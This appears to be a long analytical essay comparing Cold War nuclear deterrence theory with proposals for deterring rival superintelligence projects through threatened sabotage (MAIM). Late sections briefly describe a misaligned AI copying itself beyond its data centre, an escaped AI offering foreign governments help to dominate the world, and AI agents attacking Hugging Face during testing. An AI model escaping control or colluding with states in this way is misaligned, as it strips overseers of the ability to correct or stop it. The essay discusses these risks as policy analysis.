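Schelling concluded that the nuclear balance is stable only if neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Strategic stability here means that neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. In 1968 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, set the American standard as the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The acronym came from Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic who thought the policy was mad.

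Contrary to ordinary ideas about dangerous weapons, this reasoning implied that an accurate missile aimed at other missiles was more dangerous than a weapon that could only kill people in cities, because only the accurate missile gave its owner a reason to strike first. Schelling suggested that Americans should hope nobody would find a way to detect submarines, although the Navy had to keep trying in case the Soviet Union succeeded. He compared the balance to the old custom of exchanging hostages, though the hostages were now whole populations who remained in their own countries.

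Schelling also showed that larger arsenals could be safer than smaller ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs two for each, or 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs three for each, or 2,400. The larger the arsenal, the harder it is for a rival to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Schelling warned that this picture of a missile duel was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.

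Stability of this kind rests on several conditions, some of which the strategists stated and some of which they took for granted:

- There are few nuclear powers. Each additional one is another possible attacker, and a third country might deliberately provoke a war between two others.
- Each side can see and count the other's weapons, so it can respond to a build-up in time. But it must not be able to locate them all at once. Submarines suit both requirements because satellites can photograph them in a shipyard but cannot easily follow them at sea.
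- A country that suffers an attack can tell who carried it out. The threat of retaliation means little to an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.
- Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate, along with someone who can give the order.
- Winning by surprise brings no lasting prize worth more than peace. In Schelling's model, if a successful surprise attack is worth three times as much as peace, both sides will attack unless the chance of achieving surprise is below one in three.

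Once both superpowers had large arsenals, American strategists seldom had to worry that either side could gain a lasting advantage from a nuclear war, because even the winner would have had little left to enjoy. They worked hardest on making sure their weapons could survive an attack, which was also the condition for stability that government money could do most to secure.

### Where the idea came from and whom it served

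In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, traces the idea of nuclear stability to Schelling's training in the 1940s, when Schelling built mathematical models of how a national economy settles after a shock. Schelling's paper on surprise attack used similar mathematics, including the economists' term "multiplier". He wrote it in London, apparently without knowing about RAND's work on protecting bombers. Wilson disputes the usual story that strategists discovered stability by thinking logically about deterrence.

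Wohlstetter's team had been recommending such protection for years without describing it as a way to make deterrence stable. Wilson finds that the word "stability" first appeared in Wohlstetter's speaking notes in May 1958, a month after the first draft of Schelling's paper circulated. That September, Wohlstetter began a sentence in a draft with "The balance is unstable", then crossed out "unstable" and wrote instead that it takes great ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". Wilson thinks Wohlstetter and others attached a new idea to policies they had already chosen.

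The drafts are good evidence about the order of events. The link with economics is less certain, since Schelling never recognised it. Neither point shows that the theory is wrong, because a first strike against survivable forces is a bad bet whether an economist or a bomber expert makes the argument.

Wilson (2025), in *Strange stability*, makes the more serious accusation that scientists who claimed to restrain the arms race ended up serving it. These "R&D elites", as he calls them, advised the government and spoke to the public as independent experts, but they also represented weapons contractors and other military institutions. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson says they used the idea of stability flexibly, and sometimes inconsistently, to justify policies they wanted for other reasons, and that they consistently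 favoured more weapons research.

They also argued that disarmament would be unstable, because if both sides gave up their bombs, the first to rearm would have a huge advantage. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) describes how the technical language of stability drew antiwar debates away from getting rid of weapons. The argument may have suited weapons makers, but Schelling's arithmetic supports it, since ten hidden bombs matter far more in a world without nuclear weapons than in one where each side has a thousand.

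Wilson's examples include the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who published an article against missile defences in *Scientific American* in 1968. Such defences threaten stability because they could weaken the other side's retaliation. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, a reading of Wilson's book, reports that their first draft had supported a missile defence system and that the magazine's editors pressed them to change it. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers. Wilson describes a doctrine of "development without deployment", under which scientists could oppose building a weapon while taking money to improve it. Matias suspects that "safety" and "alignment" could become similarly flexible terms in debates about AI.

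Writing from the time shows how easily the theory fitted military interests. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (2005) recommended measures against surprise attack partly because they did not require a country to renounce its military policy and might eventually win the armed services' support. A 1959 commentary on Wohlstetter in Air Force Magazine concluded that America's deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

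The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is some evidence against Wilson's argument about contractors, because it rested on the theory of stability and sharply limited missile defences that contractors would gladly have built. Wilson could reply that the treaty let both countries continue their research. His most damaging criticism, which does not depend on anyone's contracts, is that if advisers could cite stability to support either a larger or a smaller arsenal, citing it settled little until someone stated the assumptions about accuracy, numbers and warning.

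### Did the superpowers accept mutual vulnerability?

The United States and the Soviet Union both kept improving counterforce weapons, which are meant to disarm an enemy by targeting its forces rather than its cities. They had little reason to do so if each could destroy the other even after being struck first. A roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of scholars of international history and security, credits Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, along with Brendan Green and Austin Long, with showing that the United States never fully accepted mutual vulnerability and spent extraordinary sums trying to escape it. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) develops this argument, and argues that American officials thought the nuclear stalemate was fragile and hoped to gain a useful advantage.

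Technical progress undermined Schelling's reassuring arithmetic. He had assumed that each missile carried one warhead with an even chance of destroying its target. By the 1980s the largest missiles carried ten warheads each. If each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a missile in its silo, an attacker could send one against each of 800 missiles and expect only 80 to survive. The attack would take 80 missiles instead of 2,400.

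Submarines were not always safe either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the US Navy could track Soviet submarines well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. American submarines could sail directly into the Atlantic or the Pacific. Soviet leaders may therefore have felt much less secure than Americans assumed when they called the balance mutual.

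Lieber argues in *The New Era of Counterforce* that the problem has become worse. Countries have protected their weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, and more accurate weapons and better remote sensing have undercut both methods. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces this challenge to *The End of MAD?*, which Lieber and Press published more than ten years earlier. They modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it could plausibly destroy every Russian long-range nuclear weapon.

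Critics doubt that technical improvements amount to a new era. Carr and MacDonald, a physicist and a nuclear scientist at MIT, accept that many technologies are getting better but want much stronger evidence that this makes arms racing nearly inevitable. Snyder, Pelopidas, Lieber, Press and others debate the same claims in *New Era or New Error?* (2019).

The stability of deterrence depends heavily on how certain an attacker needs to be of success. A navy with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have only a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten, if the chances were independent. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. So even a president with the best counterforce weapons in history might refuse to use them. But stability also depends on what the other side fears, and Soviet leaders could not be sure that an American president would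 refuse.

In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, White House aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles, and its bombers were poorly protected. Kaysen thought the attack had a fair chance of working, though he could not rule out millions of American deaths if some weapons survived. Kennedy asked his generals questions about a first strike but did not order one. By Wohlstetter's standard, the Soviet Union lacked a dependable deterrent that autumn, but the balance held. This supports Bundy's view of what leaders fear, at least in Kennedy's case.

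### Luck and the record since 1945

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars give deterrence too much credit. In a 2017 article, *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, he argued that people look back at a crisis that ended well and assume those in charge had it under control. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American generals who wanted to invade the island did not know that Soviet troops there had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

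Fear of nuclear war still helped to prevent one. It helped make Kennedy reluctant to invade, and it may have influenced the officers on the submarine. But neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have planned for the argument on board, since neither knew it was happening. Second-strike forces give leaders a reason not to start a war, but Pelopidas's examples mostly involve events that leaders did not control.

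Defenders of deterrence can point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The great powers fought two world wars in the three decades before that and have not fought another. Nuclear powers have occasionally fought each other directly, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, but each time they stopped well short of nuclear war. The threat of destruction probably had something to do with this.

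Like the absence of accidental nuclear explosions, this record is compatible with very different levels of risk. The cryptographer Martin Hellman notes that if the annual probability of deterrence failing is one in a hundred million, the danger is comparable to that of an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. If it is 1 per cent, a child born today is more likely than not to experience a nuclear war.

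The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, seventy-seven years ago. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent throughout, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 93 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent if the yearly chance had been 2 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 81 per cent. This is real evidence for the defenders, though the record is weaker evidence against a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

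Second-strike forces also cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons went unused in some wars. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam without using them, although neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had any to retaliate with. Worry about their Soviet ally may explain part of this restraint. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of it to a taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. If she is right, survivable missiles contributed less to the peace since 1945 than the theory of stability suggests.

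## Could states deter one another from building superintelligence?

American strategists tried to stop the Soviet Union from using weapons it already had. A government that fears superintelligence may want to stop a rival from building it, because a state that had it might be able to disarm everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes doing this through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

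### What would trigger sabotage

The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A rival would have reason to fear this because the state running the recursion could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the result, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

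- espionage, to learn what the rival is building;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
- physical attacks on data centres, as a last resort;
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They also recommend steps to keep the regime stable. States should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so well that only a missile could stop the work. They should learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs an ordinary chatbot, at first by spying and later through inspections.

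States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents are encouraging for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea, which did, still has them.

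### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state faces retaliation only if it uses its weapons, however many it builds. Under MAIM, rivals respond before a state has the capability, when nobody has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, accepts this description and compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The closest early Cold War parallel is therefore the preventive attack that Matthews recommended in 1950 and the Kennedy administration considered against China, although most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder stop far short of bombing.

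MAIM reverses the strategists' advice about protection. Wohlstetter wanted bombers that could survive an attack, but under MAIM a data centre that can survive one is a problem, because its owner could build a superintelligence there without interference. RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

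In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation credible. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The table combines their list with the nuclear strategists' conditions for stability.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Few players | Two superpowers owned most of the weapons | The United States and China lead, but other states could also carry out sabotage |
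| An unmistakable act to respond to | The launch of a weapon | A gradual increase in how much research AI does |
| Rivals can see and count | Satellites photograph silos and shipyards | Satellites photograph data centres but not algorithms |
| The victim knows who attacked | Usually, from a missile's path | Perhaps not, if the sabotage is covert |
| The means of responding survive | Submarines and hardened silos | Uncertain, especially against a state that already has superintelligence |
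| The response works | A few warheads can destroy cities | Sabotage may only cause a delay |
| Surprise brings no lasting prize | Even the winner would be devastated | The winner might dominate for good |
| The technology stays under control | Mostly, with some dangerous accidents | Perhaps not |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | They came to, over many years | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja think it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD, because MAD worked even when those assumptions were under strain. They have a point, since nobody attacked the Soviet Union in 1961, when its deterrent was weak. But leaders held back then partly because they feared losing cities. A government considering a cyberattack on a data centre has much less to fear, unless it could lead to nuclear war.

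Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can trace the attack. This is true when sabotage is only meant to hinder the project, but early and mild attacks on the escalation ladder are also supposed to show a rival how alarmed a particular government is. If a cooling system fails and nobody knows why, the rival learns nothing about any government's limits and may blame the wrong country.

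### When would the threat work?

Suppose a government can start a secret project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −50 if a rival sabotages it. Not starting the project is worth 0. The rival has a 60 per cent chance of detecting the project and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging it, so it stops the project 48 per cent of the time. The project's expected value is 0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 50 = 28, so the government goes ahead.

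If *s* is the chance that a rival both detects the project and successfully sabotages it, the project is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 50*s*, or 100 − 150*s*. This is negative only if *s* is more than two-thirds. A rival that detects 60 per cent of projects cannot reach that threshold through better sabotage alone, because it can stop at most 60 per cent of them. If its sabotage still worked 80 per cent of the time, it would have to detect more than 83 per cent of projects.

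The result also depends on the stakes:

| Version of the example | Chance of stopping the project needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| As above | 67% |
| Success is worth 500 | 91% |
| Success is worth 1,000 | 95% |
| Sabotage costs the government 110 instead of 50 | 48% |
| Holding back costs 25, because a rival may get there first | 83% |
| Holding back costs 50 | No chance is high enough |

The last row is close to an objection that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published days after the proposal. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try to build superintelligence.

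Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals tied their threats to the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would learn how determined it was. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing a race and learning about an opponent, and they do not show that the threat would prevent the race.

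In the example, deterrence would work without better spying if sabotage did more harm to the victim. But this could make escalation more likely, as David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Deterrence by denial threatens to make a project fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make its owner suffer in other ways and tends to be more likely to escalate. Abecassis thinks that sabotage alone is too weak to deter a state that expects to win or lose everything, so MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment.

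More rivals would strengthen the threat of sabotage, whereas each new nuclear power was another possible attacker. If a second state had the same abilities and acted independently, the chance that at least one of them stopped the project would be 1 − 0.52², or about 73 per cent, which is enough to deter the state running it. But each additional state ready to sabotage others might also do so by mistake.

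### No clear line to watch

A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI takes over research gradually. Abecassis points out that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers can add abilities after the main training. A state could therefore approach a recursion in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. Rivals that waited for the recursion itself would be acting at the last possible moment.

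Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thousands of AI systems doing research without people would be a recognisable line, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how devastating it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that NATO has no precise rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if its aircraft were never shot down.

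In both examples, the opponent has little everyday reason to do what is forbidden, but companies constantly have commercial reasons to automate more research. A vague threat might discourage a sudden, obvious dash for superintelligence, but it would be much less useful against ordinary business that gradually became dangerous. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor that more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

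### Hidden progress and hidden computers

Even a clear line is useless if states can't tell when a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on counting chips, data centres and computing power. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much and are much easier to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

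A government that cannot see these things may miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Attacks on harmless projects could be common. Suppose one large computing project in twenty is a real bid, and analysts raise the alarm about 60 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about 24 per cent of their alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

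The two countries may also differ in how well they can detect each other's projects. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, though many Chinese companies publish their models. Suppose China could detect 90 per cent of secret American projects, the United States could detect only 50 per cent of Chinese ones, and sabotage were as effective as before. China would then stop 72 per cent of American projects, and the United States would stop 40 per cent of Chinese ones. With the stakes in the original example, the threat of sabotage would deter the United States but not China.

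Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect inspections and devices that verify chips' locations to help eventually, but doubt that states would accept such measures without pressure. Abecassis finds this circular. To demand inspections, a state must threaten to respond when its rival crosses a line, but it needs the inspections to know when the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but overestimating a rival's progress does more harm if a government has already promised to attack based on such an estimate.

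Spying is also hard to separate from stealing. Arnold warns that spies who can judge how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal what they find and use it to get there first. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay saw this as an advantage, because stealing a model narrows the gap between two countries, which makes the leader less threatening.

Sabotaging the computers would also be difficult. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could spread its training across many sites, bury its data centres or rebuild after an attack. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that developers can restore a copy of a model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11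 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the original example, each secret project has a 52 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. A government that could make three independent attempts would have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.48³) of completing at least one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that developing the most capable models currently takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. States could also block the fragile supply chains for the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres and supply chains would take time and money, so a state that did it would fall behind in the race. This is a good argument about present conditions, but it assumes that AI will keep needing enormous data centres.

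If that changes, the regime could become more dangerous instead of fading away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to want weak security. Delaney includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would help MAIM. But a laboratory left open to Chinese saboteurs may also be open to criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

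### How much would the first to arrive gain?

All of this assumes that being first is very valuable. An article in Lawfare questions this because weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others that could afford them, and software is even easier to copy. The article predicts a continuing competition with no end point. Wildeford and Delaney similarly estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They also expect that nuclear powers could protect enough of their weapons to retaliate against a state with superintelligence.

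Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would make small leads much more important. If AI capability by some measure doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If a recursion cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make the country 64 times as capable. The rival might still steal the better model, but it would have less time to do so and might have fewer computers to run it on.

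MAIM works best when a lead is large enough to frighten a rival but grows slowly enough for the rival to react. If leads stay small, states have little reason to sabotage one another. If leads can suddenly become decisive, states have strong reason to sabotage rivals, but the prize is also large enough to justify trying to build superintelligence and risking getting caught. In the example, when success is worth 1,000, a rival has to stop more than 95 per cent of projects.

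Some critics go further and claim that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither state would gain by changing course alone. They imagine that superintelligence offers a limitless prize and conclude that racing always beats restraint. But Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players, choices and payoffs has at least one such equilibrium, although the players may have to choose partly at random. The critics' example suggests that the equilibrium may be a race or mutual sabotage instead of mutual restraint. Their assumption of an infinite prize is also too strong, since it would justify any gamble with any chance of success.

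### From sabotage to war

A threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American leaders knew this, they could ignore China's threat of sabotage.

The threat might also lead to war in the way Schelling described, with each side attacking because it expects the other to. Arnold imagines a government that expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it had better attack first. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watches the other with near paranoia for a moment that neither knows how to recognise.

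According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these critics are objecting to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that a state that feared permanent subjugation would consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory of it, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give it something to try before missiles. This is persuasive if governments already believe in the danger, but if they don't, a public doctrine and prepared attacks could create the fear that the doctrine was meant to manage.

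In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that governments would currently go to war over AI. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if recursive self-improvement were visibly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. War between the United States and China is already conceivable over Taiwan, which supplies many of the world's advanced chips.

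Delaney puts the chance that MAIM would work at about 25 per cent, assuming the United States is the leader. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then do enough damage to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The three figures are personal judgements, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

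### What formal models add

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised May 2026) uses a model to explain why fear of a catastrophe might not slow a race. Suppose one state, the leader, can deploy a superintelligence that costs 10 to build and has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gets a prize of *V* and the other state, the follower, gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose 200. The leader's expected payoff from deploying is 0.5*V* − 100 − 10, and the follower's is −100.

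Both payoffs contain the same −100, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above 20, but the project has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because states deploy there even though they expect a net loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the threshold for leading would still be 20, and the suicide region would extend to 2,020. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits avoids the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe makes it less willing to attack.

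A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 20. That is more than the 10 it costs to build the system, so the state would deploy even if there were no prize.

Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the race has already started and the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and restraint can be stable if the risk from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. With the prize set at 100, Tan's payoffs show the difference. A state that expects its rival to deploy does better by going first (−60) than by holding back (−100). If it expects its rival to hold back indefinitely, it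 does better by holding back too (0) than by deploying (−60). Both a race and a joint pause are then stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

Sabotage could change this calculation because it hurts only the state that deploys. In the example, a penalty of more than 40 would make going first worse than following. Tan proposes legal liability for the same purpose, along with an agreement to share the prize. But no court could collect damages from a state that had just become dominant, and sabotage would have to happen before the state reached that position.

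Two other models published in 2026 examine how states might come to show restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and derives how bad the outcomes must be before a moratorium serves their own interests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a leading state that wants to avoid a preventive attack. That state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty, whereas in older models of deterrence a state tries to show that it will fight. The rival must decide whether to believe the leading state before the advantage arrives.

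Such a promise is hard to make binding, because a state that became dominant could break it without fear of punishment. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build replacements that lack that rule. China would need to verify the training, but researchers still cannot reliably tell what aims a model has, so China would have good reason to be sceptical.

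Leaders' public remarks in 2026 have not been reassuring. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*. Neither official told the other side in these remarks what would provoke sabotage.

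Researchers at RAND propose making sabotage pointless instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry and calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr proposes something similar, with a formal American promise not to attack China's AI programme. Both proposals are closer to Wohlstetter's advice than MAIM is, because they protect what a rival might attack. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country gets a decisive lead. If that is wrong, protected data centres would make it easier for the leading state to finish building superintelligence.

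### A system that already exists

Perfect deterrence between states would keep nuclear missiles in their silos, but it would not make AI safe, because a government can lose control of a system it never meant to use against anyone. Rendall and colleagues list three risks of a race: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of the system. They consider only the third to be without precedent in earlier arms races.

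MAIM addresses part of this risk. A state may sabotage a rival's recursion because it fears a loss of control, and each project it stops or discourages is one less chance for a misaligned superintelligence to appear. But the threat of sabotage influences only governments' decisions about projects they recognise as dangerous. If a model that everyone considered acceptable turned out to be misaligned, rivals would have had no reason to intervene. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in a company's routine testing rather than a bid for world dominance.

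Once a misaligned system exists, threatening the state that built it may achieve nothing, because that state may no longer be able to stop it. Destroying its data centre would help only if the system had not copied itself elsewhere. A government could try to deter the system itself, but a government that intends to destroy the system has little to offer it in return for restraint.

The system might also exploit the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that was losing the race and had already tried sabotage would have an obvious reason to accept.

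## Which lessons of nuclear strategy survive these differences?

Threats of retaliation depend on what a weapon can do, so lessons about them carry over poorly from missiles to AI. Lessons about misjudging a rival, or offering it terms it is bound to refuse, carry over better because these mistakes depend more on the people involved. American nuclear history contains a damaging example of each mistake, and RAND's analysts were involved in the first.

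### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the American alarm about a "missile gap" to these events. If Soviet factories could build missiles quickly, the Soviet Union might soon have enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, the danger Wohlstetter had warned about.

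By the summer of 1958, according to the passages from Ellsberg's memoir in *Are you really in a race?*, the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. Kennedy made the gap a major issue in the 1960 election. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records what the agencies were forecasting that year:

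| Source of the 1960 forecast | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

New satellite photographs undermined all of these numbers. In mid-1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. A memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian called this probably too high and reported opinions ranging from "a few" to 125. That September the intelligence agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which they called a "sharp downward revision", in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the same office.

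Ellsberg remembered the new figure as exactly four missiles, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The American Prospect (1994) also gives four, on low alert. Belfield dates this discovery to June 1961, which is too early to fit the official record. The two figures may be compatible, since analysts who had found four missiles at one site could still allow for others they had not found. If four is right, the Air Force's forecast was fifty times too high and the Army and Navy's more than twelve times.

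The United States had built more missiles than the Soviet Union by either of two estimates. Ellsberg put the American force at about forty ICBMs, and The American Prospect puts it at 185, along with more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs.

Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had also inferred what Soviet leaders would order from what Soviet factories could produce. British analysts had much the same raw evidence but made different assumptions, and they came closer to the truth about ICBMs. The Soviet Union did eventually acquire hundreds of missiles. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* for mid-1964 gives 205 to 235 launchers, about what the Army and Navy had expected a year earlier.

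The corrected number also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet intentions. Khrushchev had passed up the only years when he might have built a force able to disarm the United States. Ellsberg concluded that this "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been. He later wrote of himself and his RAND colleagues, "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe." But the American build-up continued after the correction, and the Air Force put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

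### Is the United States in a race with China?

Belfield draws three lessons for people who work on AI. They should make sure they are really in a race, be careful about secrecy, and avoid giving up their power as experts too easily. Belfield feared that AI researchers would persuade themselves that a dangerous rival was about to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They would then back a crash programme costing perhaps $84 billion a year. That was 0.4 per cent of American national income, the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

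Spending has already passed that level. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists put current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. Companies are spending this money mainly to beat one another, so a sprint has begun without any scare about a foreign lead.

The first lesson still applies even though China is plainly building advanced AI. China's work does weaken Belfield's other historical example, the Manhattan Project, whose scientists thought they were racing Hitler when Germany had in fact decided against a serious bomb programme in 1942. The missile gap is a closer match for the present, because the Soviet Union really was building ICBMs and had tested one first. Americans were wrong about how many it would build, how soon, and for what purpose. Similarly, everyone can agree that Chinese companies are training powerful models and still disagree about whether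 China's leaders want to be first to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they do.

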